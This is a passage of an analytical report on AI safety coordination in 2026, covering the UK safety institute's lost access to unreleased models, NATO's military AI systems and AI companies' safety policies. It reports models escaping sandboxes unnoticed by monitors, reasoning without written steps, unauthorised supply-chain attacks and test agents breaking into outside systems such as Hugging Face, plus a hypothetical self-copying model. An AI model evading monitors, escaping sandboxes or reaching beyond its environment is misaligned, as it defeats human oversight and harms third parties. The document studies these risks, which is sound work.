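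It is also unclear whether the request explains the limits on access to Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House told companies in September to stop sharing models, and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict access. But Anthropic launched the model on 1 September. Either the request reached the company earlier, or Anthropic held the model back for other reasons. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the American government to expand access to international partners, which suggests that officials were already involved.

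The British government said little in public. The Cabinet Office stated that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. Privately, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied the Americans, according to a Telegraph report that Butcher summarises. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) noted that American officials and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked them about it. The Telegraph also reported that AISI was regaining access to Google DeepMind's models, which the September reports had not mentioned.

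### Which models AISI missed

| Model | Released in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Probably; AISI tested it that week |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Probably not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Yes |

It is unclear whether AISI got access to the models of 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that it would not and called this the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. But that article relied on Politico's account of what the White House had asked for, and neither company confirmed what it had done. Stan's article, published the same day, names only Mythos 5.1 as a model that Anthropic had withheld.

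Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that external evaluators "including" Frontier Design and METR tested the model before release. Anthropic would have had good reason to name a well-known government institute if it had taken part, so the omission is slight evidence that it didn't, though "including" allows for testers Anthropic didn't name. There is no comparable evidence about Sol and Luna.

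### What the missing tests cost

Forty days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the report of the reversal. For about the first 30, AISI had suspended its highest-risk hacking tests anyway. The American policy therefore prevented at most about ten days of the work that worried officials in Washington most. AISI could have run its other tests throughout, including those for biological and chemical dangers.

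AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra gives an idea of what it might have found. On 28 September AISI published an evaluation of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. In simulations, Astra made such attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Mythos 5 had attempted the same kind of attack on a real project in July. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was the obvious model to test next, and AISI already had records of 43 earlier runs for comparison. Anthropic could run a similar test itself, but the public would then have only the company's word for the result.

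AISI may also have lost a chance to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards before the model's public release. Its testers had made quick progress against Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Fable 5.1, but it also allowed every user of the model to search source code for security flaws. After the release, AISI could try to break the safeguards like any other customer, but by then criminals could try too.

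American agencies may have used the time to repair flaws in their own systems, but no public figures show how many flaws they found, or whether they would have found fewer with AISI working alongside them. None of the reports links an attack or accident to the missing British tests. The direct harm was probably modest, largely because the dispute was short and Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users.

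### Who was checking for what

CAISI and AISI overlap most on computer security, the subject of both the work NIST described and the Kimi K3 assessment. AISI has also published tests of whether models can manipulate people, copy themselves to other computers, sabotage safety research or evade the systems that monitor them. If governments left any hazard untested that September, it was probably one of these.

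CAISI may run such tests without publishing them. The Trump administration kept its testing framework private, and Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer their models because they knew too little about the process. AISI knew which models it had not received, but it could not know which of its usual tests CAISI had covered unless the Americans told it. Anthropic was better placed to know both because it had decided who got the model.

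Other allies knew even less. The UK government says that AISI's findings inform its work with international counterparts. An Australian official who heard nothing from AISI about Mythos 5.1 could have learned from the newspapers that Britain had not tested the model, but not whether the United States had tested it instead. The Cabinet Office's statement would not have helped, because it was about collaboration in general and did not mention the missing test.

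The White House knew that its request would leave AISI without the models, so the choice was deliberate and better communication would not have prevented it. A coordination failure could have followed if AISI had left a hazard to CAISI in the mistaken belief that the Americans were testing for it. There is no evidence that this happened in September, but neither government published anything that would have revealed it.

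### Testing in turn or at the same time

The American policy asked AISI to wait. Whether that makes anyone less safe depends on whether the company also waits. Suppose each institute, working independently, catches 90% of flaws in three weeks, missing 46% of the remaining flaws each week.

| Arrangement | Weeks before release | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|
| One institute alone | 3 | 10% |
| Both at the same time | 3 | 1% |
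| First institute for two weeks, then the second for one | 3 | 10% |
| First institute for three weeks, then the second for three | 6 | 1% |

If the release date is fixed, two institutes that take turns catch no more than one institute working alone, because they share the same three weeks. The company would have to delay its release by another three weeks to match the results of parallel testing. METR had only two working weeks with Opus 5.5. If AISI had waited for American agencies to finish within a period that short, it might have had a few days to test the model, or none.

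Testing in turn has some advantages. The company can fix what the first institute finds, and the second can then test a model closer to the one the public will use. The second institute can also concentrate on hazards that the first one skipped, if it gets a full account of the earlier tests. At best, a good handover could catch more problems than two institutes would by duplicating each other's work. But the second institute may relax when it sees that the first has found nothing, as Cymek's image inspectors did. AISI could guard against this by running a few standard tests of its own before reading the American results.

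A company that delays a model's release may still be exposed to some dangers, because its staff are already using the model. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the reported reversal, warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. An institute that has to wait its turn for access may start testing too late to catch those risks.

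### What AISI found in Mythos 5.2

AISI's next major publication on unreleased models, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reported that monitoring was becoming less reliable. Companies often use one AI model to read another's actions and written reasoning so that they can stop the monitored model before it does harm. The technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), says that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

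One problem is that models increasingly don't need to write their reasoning down, and a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't catch a plan the model never wrote out. According to a summary of the findings by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without showing any working. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take the student about 6 minutes.

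AISI also told models to break out of a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, which AISI left out of the 45% figure. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs in the weakest one. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps, so a better sandbox would have helped a good deal.

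The October reversal may not have contributed to the Astra result, since AISI already had that model in early September. The Mythos 5.2 result did require the kind of access AISI lacked for Mythos 5.1, because customers can't switch off a model's safeguards. The newest model in the sandbox test, which AISI called by the code name DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. AISI did not reveal who had made it. Withholding the developer's name may encourage companies to hand over models early, but an allied government that reads the result can't tell which model to be careful with.

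## Artificial intelligence in NATO operations

An officer reading an ally's intelligence report may not know whether an AI model helped produce it, or which one. This matters more now that NATO runs an AI-enabled command system on its classified network and lets its staff build applications for it. In November 2026, participants in a cyber exercise in Estonia built AI agents with OpenAI's help. Neither the command system nor the agents are known to have caused an accident, but a senior NATO officer has warned that members' AI systems may develop in incompatible ways. The shared command system could create a different problem by making a single AI error look like agreement between allies.

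### Two systems and who controls them

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors into a picture of the battlefield. NATO bought its own version on 25 March 2025 to help officers combine intelligence, choose targets and plan operations, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) by the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which buys much of the alliance's technology. The purchase took only six months, and the allies agreed to it without competitive bidding, as Rozouvan reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026) puts the price at €480 million.

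The Maven Smart System became fully operational with NATO on 22 June 2026. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that it supports several AI models, including some from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer directing the project, said that NATO keeps the data on its own servers and that the system gained more than 50 applications in 2025. He has a team of eight, but told AFCEA, an association for military communications, that he expected "hundreds of builders" across the alliance by the end of the year.

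This is a quick way to get useful software, but it also makes practical drift more likely. Two headquarters could build slightly different tools for spotting the same kind of vehicle, and each could assume the other's works like its own. A NATO vice admiral told Janes that users were still "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

Participants in Crossed Swords, an exercise held in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November, produced the agents using Daybreak, an OpenAI programme that gives vetted users access to its cybersecurity models. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, credits the agents to "NATO operators", but Teige (2026), in *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill*, counts over 250 participants from more than 40 countries, some of which must be outside the 32-member alliance. OpenAI presents Daybreak as a tool for defenders, while Kovacs (2026),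 in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, describes training for offensive operations. The two uses overlap because attackers and defenders both start by looking for security flaws.

NATO also uses OpenAI's models outside exercises. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, counting both input and output. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so some 60,000 people would have to read full-time to keep up. Much of this text is probably repetition, because agents reread the same text many times, but people can still check only a small part of it.

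| | Maven Smart System NATO | OpenAI's models and the exercise agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies it | Palantir, with AI models from several companies | OpenAI supplies the models; participants built the agents |
| Who approves it | NATO's Security Accreditation Board, for the classified network | NCIA arranges access for NATO's core institutions; who approves each agent is unclear |
| Who updates it | NATO staff add applications; Palantir presumably updates the core software | Presumably OpenAI, for the models |
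| Who can switch it off | Only the customer, according to Palantir | Probably OpenAI as well as the user |

SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* announced the Security Accreditation Board's approval of the system. That approval concerns whether Maven can safely handle classified information, so an officer who hears that it has "full accreditation" still doesn't know whether anyone has measured how often its targets are wrong.

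Who could switch Maven off became an urgent question in October 2026, when Ukraine reported that its Starshield satellite terminals had stopped working on fast-moving platforms such as interceptor drones. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, because President Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's European business, responded that Maven had "no kill switches" and that neither the company nor the American government could turn it off (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*).

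Mosley has a product to sell, but his claim is plausible for software that runs on NATO's own servers. Even so, an American export order could stop Palantir from supplying updates and repairs, and the system would then get worse over months. OpenAI can count NATO's tokens, which suggests that its models run on computers it controls or at least monitors. If so, NATO could lose them as suddenly as other allies lost Anthropic's models before the Ankara summit.

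### What NATO and AUKUS have promised

NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits its members to six principles for military AI. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* lists them as lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Traceability is the most useful here because it lets people work out how a system reached a result. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But CSIS points out that each principle needs detailed guidance before anyone can apply it, and that NATO cannot enforce AI standards.

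A newer document, the Alliance Digital Strategy (NATO, 2026), gives NATO some leverage. It commits NATO to speeding up the use of AI "with consideration for" the agreed principles. National governments are only "advised and strongly encouraged" to follow the strategy, but it becomes mandatory when they connect to the shared networks that NATO uses to run operations. The standards they must meet to connect cover matters such as data labels, security and access, but don't require an ally to explain how it trained a model or to accept another ally's output.

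AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has gone further by sharing the AI models themselves. In April 2023 the three countries operated a mixed group of drones and ground vehicles in southern England, exchanging AI models and retraining them during flight. That December their defence ministers announced that they would use common AI algorithms on several systems, including P-8A patrol aircraft, to process data from each country's sonobuoys, the floating sensors that listen for submarines. If the common algorithm mistakes a certain kind of fishing boat for a submarine, all three countries will make the same mistake, even though each has its own sensors.

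### Lin-Greenberg's argument

Before most of these systems existed, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argued in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that AI would make alliances harder to run. He expected it to aggravate three old problems rather than create wholly new ones.

Allies are slow to act because they must first reconcile different interests, and AI could give them less time to do so. In the 1970s, NATO analysts cut their estimate of how long the Warsaw Pact would need to prepare an invasion from 30 days to 14, which left NATO's leaders four days to deliberate instead of a week. NATO responded by letting commanders order some defensive measures without waiting for politicians, improving communications and holding more exercises. AI could shorten the time for deliberation again, from days to minutes, if it finds a mobile missile launcher that will soon drive away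 or lets an enemy attack faster.

Sharing data for AI is also difficult for allies. They usually share finished intelligence, such as a briefing that gives a conclusion without explaining how analysts reached it. But training and running an AI system requires large quantities of raw images and signals, which can reveal how good a country's satellites are. Governments also worry about how allies will use the data. Lin-Greenberg gives the example of Turkey, which may have used intelligence meant for the fight against Islamic State to attack Kurdish forces. An enemy can also corrupt a shared data set by targeting the ally with the weakest data security.

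Lin-Greenberg expected AI to divide NATO between allies that have it and allies that don't. A similar division appeared in the 1999 air war over Kosovo, when many members had few precision-guided weapons or little training in using them, so a handful of allies carried out most of the campaign. He placed the United States, Britain and Germany among the countries most ready to use AI, and ranked Spain, Turkey and Montenegro lower.

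### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

NATO members have had difficulty sharing data. In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine who oversees NATO's intelligence policy, said that commercial satellite data mostly reached the alliance through "exceptions and workarounds". Any common system for sharing it would have to work across 32 national classification systems. The Atlantic Council describes allied surveillance data as fragmented and selectively shared. Members also disagree on what makes a cloud computing service "sovereign", which delays purchases and makes systems harder to connect, according to an analysis quoted in RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025).

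The gap in capability looks different from the one he predicted. NATO bought Maven, a system no small member could have developed alone, for its headquarters, and staff from all 32 countries took part in an exercise that used it, according to Joint Warfare Centre's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 Concludes* (2026). Germany, one of his AI "haves", refused to buy Maven for its own forces. The head of its cyber command called it "inconceivable" to let a private company's employees into the national military database. Mosley replied that customers could run the system without the company's employees. France also declined and built its own system, Arcadia. On 30 November, Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland, which was not seen as a leader in AI in 2020, had signed a contract for Maven.

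So these countries differ mainly over which supplier to trust, and even that depends on the task. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) reports that national cyber agencies in France and Germany accepted access to OpenAI's models. Finding flaws in software may seem less risky to them than handing over a map of their own forces. The results are also easier to check, because a project's maintainers can confirm them, while a commander with a satellite image of a forest has nobody comparable to ask. In a European review that used several companies' models on 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed 95% of 88 suspected flaws.

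Lin-Greenberg's argument that AI will leave allies less time to decide has the least evidence. Colonel David wants to connect sensors and weapons in several countries in a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", which would speed up operations. But no published account describes an allied decision that went wrong because AI left too little time. AI could also give allies more time. Suppose they have 60 minutes to respond to a threat and their analysts need 40 of them, which leaves 20 for discussion. If AI cuts the analysis to 5 minutes, the allies have 55 minutes for discussion. If the enemy's AI also cuts the original hour to 20 minutes, they have 15. The argument therefore depends on whether AI speeds up an attack by more minutes than it saves the analysts, which nobody has measured.

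### When allied models disagree

Lynch was more worried about incompatible systems than about speed. In the speech reported in Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), he imagined two members that each train a model on their own images, labels and priorities. Their reports to a NATO commander contradict each other, and the commander has no good way to choose between them. Lynch called for agreed standards on how countries train and document models, how they mark reports that AI helped produce, and what confidence level a model's output must reach before anyone acts on it. He thought the next three years would determine whether the standards came before or after the technology. He also acknowledged that NATO already had an AI policy framework and staff working on it, according to Autonomy Global's *NATO's GEOINT Imperative*.

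Accounts of Lynch's remedy differ. Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026) reports that he wanted one common AI model for the alliance. Breaking Defense quotes him as asking for "common AI model documentation", which is very different and probably what he meant. A single model would eliminate the contradictory reports, but two allies who both consulted it would no longer be checking each other.

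Contradictory reports at least warn a commander that something is wrong. False agreement gives no such warning.

### One alert that looks like two sources

The following example is an illustration. The allies, times and numbers are invented, but each step follows from an ordinary habit or rule.

1. At 04:10 a shared model flags some vehicles in a forest clearing as missile launchers. It sends the same alert to Ally A and Ally B.
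2. Ally A's analyst treats the alert as advice. Cloud has moved in and she can't get a second image, so at 04:20 she sends Ally B a report of "possible missile launchers". Her country's rules on protecting sources forbid her to mention where the information came from.
3. Ally B's officer already has the alert on his screen, but he needs two sources before he can propose a target. He reads Ally A's report, takes it for the second source, and at 04:25 marks the launchers as confirmed by a partner.
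4. Ally A's analyst sees this and assumes that Ally B has a source of its own. At 04:30 she changes "possible" to "probable".
5. A NATO commander now has the original alert and matching reports from two allies. All three rest on one model's reading of one image.

Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, and it is much older than AI. The 1994 fighter pilots made a similar mistake over Iraq, when each took the other's words as support for the same misidentification. A shared model makes circular reporting easier because it gives several allies the same claim at once, and each can pass it on in its own format.

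The effect on the commander can be large. Suppose that one in ten such groups of vehicles are launchers, and that the model flags 90% of launchers and 10% of harmless vehicles. Out of 100 groups, it will flag 9 of the 10 launchers and 9 of the 90 harmless groups, so an alert has a 50% chance of being right. A second alert for the same group, from an equally accurate source, would raise that chance to 90% if the two sources were independent.

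| Sources the commander counts | Chance of launchers if all are independent | Chance if all repeat one alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 99% | 50% |

The commander may order a strike believing that the identification of launchers is 99% certain, when the true probability is only 50%. If Ally A's analyst had examined the image closely herself, her report would have added some evidence, and the probability would be higher than 50%. It would still be below 90%, because she would have been looking at the same image.

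This would be a coordination failure by the working test. If Ally B's officer had known that Ally A's report came from the same alert he saw on his own screen, he would have known he had only one source and could not have proposed the target. There is no public evidence that this has happened with Maven, but the conditions for it exist because NATO's headquarters use the system and, according to SHAPE, nine members were using versions of it before NATO bought its own.

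### Conflicting national rules

Neither officer in the example broke a rule. Ally B's two-source rule works only if Ally B knows where its information comes from, and Ally A could not disclose this under its rule on protecting sources. Ally A could not send the image either, so Ally B could not examine it.

Rules on human approval can conflict in the same way. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". Both phrases allow very different practices. One country might require an officer to study the image of every target, while another might let an officer approve a list of 30 targets after reading a line about each. If the second country passes on a target marked "approved by a human", the first may think somebody has studied the image.

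Allies are also bound by different targeting laws. Most NATO members have ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States and Turkey have not, although the United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. An ally may therefore be legally unable to strike on evidence that its partner considers sufficient. Public opinion adds further limits. In a survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 72% of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans, and he suggests that a German government might refuse to let an ally use them from its territory. If allies discover such a limit during a crisis, they will have to rewrite their plan in the time remaining.

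Allies can save time by agreeing in advance what a commander may do without asking. NATO considered this for missile defence because an incoming missile would leave ministers no time to talk. Lin-Greenberg supports it for AI but admits that junior commanders might use force in ways their governments would not want, or be deceived by an enemy. Delegating authority would also make the duplicated alert more dangerous, because fewer people would have a chance to notice the duplication.

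### Exercises, standards and liaison officers

The simplest way to avoid counting the same alert twice is to label it. If the shared model gave every alert a number, and every report based on an alert had to include that number, Ally B's computer could match the report to the alert and count them as one source. Ally A would reveal that it had used the alert, but nothing about its own satellites or agents.

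NATO already has much of what it would need to label reports with the AI model that produced them. Maven complies with two NATO standards for labelling data. STANAG 4774 sets out how to mark who may see a piece of information, and STANAG 4778 sets out how to keep that mark attached to it. Neither by itself requires anyone to record which model produced a report, but the method of attachment could be used for that too. NATO has hundreds of these standardisation agreements and is good at writing them. It has also connected members' systems before. In Afghanistan, troops from more than three dozen countries began with computer networks that mostly could not exchange data, until NATO built a shared network and drafted agreements on what could go on it. It will be harder to persuade members to fill in the new label when their own rules treat every source as secret.

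Exercises could show whether people use such labels correctly under pressure. Public accounts of Steadfast Deterrence 2026 don't suggest that it tested this. Major General Ruprecht von Butler, who commands the centre that ran it, said that Maven automated parts of the script and the opposing side's responses. Crossed Swords emphasized human oversight, but it was a cyber exercise. In a useful exercise, the organizers would plant one false alert in the shared system without telling the players, then count how many separate sources seemed to report it by the time it reached the commander. The exercise should include allies with their own systems, such as France, since they would fight alongside Maven's users in a war.

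Liaison officers can catch what the labels miss. An Ally A officer in Ally B's headquarters could ask her own analysts whether their report came from the shared alert, then tell Ally B yes or no without disclosing anything else. This would work only if she knew how both countries used the model and the rules gave her a few minutes to ask. Liaison officers could not have helped the Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide.

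## Safety commitments among AI companies

Allied armies can post liaison officers in one another's headquarters, but an AI company mostly has to judge what its competitors will do from their published safety policies. Some of these policies let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without them. A mistaken belief that one company has done so could therefore lead several others to weaken their safeguards.

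Although the companies are business rivals, each would gain from hearing about a dangerous fault that another had found. It is a coordination failure among allies when a company says nothing about a fault because it assumes the others already know, but ordinary rivalry when it stays silent to hurt a competitor. A failure to pause AI development falls between the two, because a company may want everyone to stop and still lose badly by stopping alone.

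Rivalry between AI companies sometimes helps safety practices spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then became much more interested in those practices. He has an obvious motive to believe this and gives no figures, but good practices could plausibly spread this way between companies that don't trust each other.

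### What the policies promise

A frontier safety policy states which dangerous AI abilities will make a company add safeguards or halt development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine elements that these policies tend to contain, including conditions for halting development and a timetable for tests. The list does not include a duty to warn other developers.

Companies revise these documents often. The table compares Anthropic's policy of February 2026 with the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025.

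| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Listed dangerous abilities, which the company weighs in regular risk reports | "High" or "Critical" ability in areas such as biology and hacking | An ability near a "critical capability level" |
| Whom the company tells | The public, through the risk reports | Its own safety advisers, leaders and board, and the public when it releases a model | Its own reviewers, and governments if a model poses a serious risk that it has not dealt with |
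| If a rival goes ahead without the safeguard | It may go ahead too | It may lower its requirements after confirming the facts and announcing the change | It may decide not to adopt the safeguard |

The reasoning behind the last row is that if a competitor already sells a dangerous ability, one company's restraint prevents little harm. This is reasonable when the company is right about its competitor. But suppose Company A sees Company B release a model that answers advanced questions about viruses, apparently without a safeguard. B in fact checks the identity of everyone who can ask such questions, but A can't see this from outside. A lowers its own requirements and announces the change. Company C would have ignored a rumour about B, but it takes A's announcement seriously and lowers its requirements too.

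A truthful answer from B would have stopped this. OpenAI's rule that it must first confirm the facts is a good protection, but none of the three policies requires B to answer a competitor's questions.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise and its delay

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such promises made little sense while competitors continued. The company kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

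By June, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to an essay of its own quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). Its earlier promise had let competitors assume, at least on paper, that it would stop regardless of what they did. Now its choice depends on what it believes about them, as in the stag hunt, where doubt alone can prevent cooperation even when everyone wants it. But if Anthropic had privately decided that it would never stop alone, keeping the promise would only have misled its allies, and withdrawing it gave everyone a more accurate picture.

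On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had, on its own, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. In a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explains that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. No incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

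Competitors could not have predicted this from the February policy, and they learned of it after the decision. It is still better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than another pledge would be, because Anthropic gave something up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days. The group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland thinks a deal with China is probably necessary, and an understanding among American companies could not replace it.

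### The White House accord

Two months before the delay, on 29 September, six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's new term for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
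2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them.

This could catch many mistakes inside one company, but the reports go to that company's own board, so a rival with the same fault would not see them. The only part of the accord that involves other companies is a promise to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices. That promise was not very new. In July 2023 seven companies, four of which also signed the accord, had promised the Biden White House to share information on managing AI risks with one another and with governments, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023).

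The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Amodei as telling reporters that it was only "a start". Outside checks would give each signatory some reason to trust the others' safeguards if the companies shared the results with one another.

### Who heard about the test incidents

Recent incidents prompted the clause on hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By 6 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported incidents in which models under test got into outside systems or otherwise reached beyond their test environments. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four such incidents.

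Mascellino gives dates only for public reports and doesn't say whether OpenAI or Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, or how soon one told the other. His account therefore can't show whether Hugging Face lost time it needed to protect its users. There may have been an earlier chance to act, since Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic and Meta were running their own tests, and a warning from OpenAI might have led them to check whether their models could reach the internet, though it would have come too late to prevent any incident that had already happened.

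The companies had a channel for such a warning through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. But Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how the agreement works, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a warning was shared under it. He lists the Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Hugging Face, the company that most needed to know, was not a member, and neither was xAI.

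Legal reporting duties might not have filled the gap. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify. The report also goes to the state rather than to the victim or other developers. Butcher writes that in October, as Britain regained access to unreleased American models, its government was planning to tighten the rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches of their systems.

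### Plans for when prevention fails

AI companies' safety policies mainly aim to stop a dangerous model from getting out. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that they leave the companies unprepared to act together if one does. Each policy sets triggers for the company's own decisions, such as when to withhold a release, but other companies, cloud providers and governments don't know what the company would do next, or why. In an emergency, all of these groups would be having some of their most important conversations for the first time.

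A model might copy itself out of its developer's control but fail to improve itself. It is unclear how dangerous that would be, and current policies have no explicit trigger for it. Other fields have prepared better for ambiguous events. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time, even while they are unsure what they are dealing with. Nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying accidents, so they don't have to argue about terminology during one.

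Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write the scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario that concerned them, stating the threshold for acting, the action and the resources set aside for it. The registry would compare the plans, look for gaps and run drills. The scenarios could be public while the plans stayed confidential.

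In an invented example of what the comparison might reveal, a model has copied itself onto rented servers. The developer plans to ask the cloud provider to shut them down. The provider plans to wait for a government order, because it can't cut off a paying customer on a competitor's word. The government plans to issue an order once the provider has confirmed what is running on the servers, but the provider won't look without an order. Each plan is sensible by itself, but the provider and the government end up waiting for each other while the model keeps running. Someone reading all three plans could spot this in a few minutes.

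The registry is only a proposal, and Mengesha acknowledges that it could fail. Organisations may file impressive plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out, and companies may try to keep awkward scenarios off the list. The registry could even create the kind of false belief it is meant to remove, if everyone relaxes because a plan is on file. He suggests bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its own trigger was met, and better access to public computing power or government contracts for companies with good plans. The drills may matter most, since allies learn little from a plan that nobody has tried. Written procedures did not prevent the Black Hawk shootdown over Iraq.

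### Cooperation when nobody knows the danger line

Mengesha supports his case with experiments by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, who used a game about climate change to study how groups behave when they don't know how much effort will avert a disaster.

German students played in groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Players could propose a group target and announce how much they planned to give, but neither was binding.

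When everyone knows the threshold is 150 chips, the game resembles a stag hunt. If all ten players give 15 chips, each receives €32.50. If nobody gives anything, each receives €16. A player who expects the others to give their share would lose €15 by holding back one chip to save €1.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range. An extra chip now makes the loss a little less likely instead of preventing it for certain. If the range runs from 100 to 200, each chip within it cuts the risk by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to every player, plus the usual 5 cents.

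| Where the threshold may lie | Worth of a €1 chip to its buyer | Worth to all ten players |
|---|---|---|
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | €15.50 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | €8.00 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | €2.00 |

In all three rows the group gains from the chip. But once the range is wider than about 16 chips, the buyer loses money on it, and the stag hunt turns into a Prisoner's Dilemma. The students behaved much as expected from these payoffs. Groups that knew the threshold, or nearly knew it, often avoided the loss, while those facing a wide range almost always suffered it despite their pledges.

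Mengesha's explanation is that uncertainty makes each player doubt that the others will act. This is partly right, but the table suggests that when the range is wide, even a player who is sure the others will act does better by holding back. A registry that only shared plans would therefore not be enough, but a penalty might be. In the bottom row, a player who forfeited more than 80 cents for each chip withheld would have reason to pay, and Mengesha's bonds would work in the same way.

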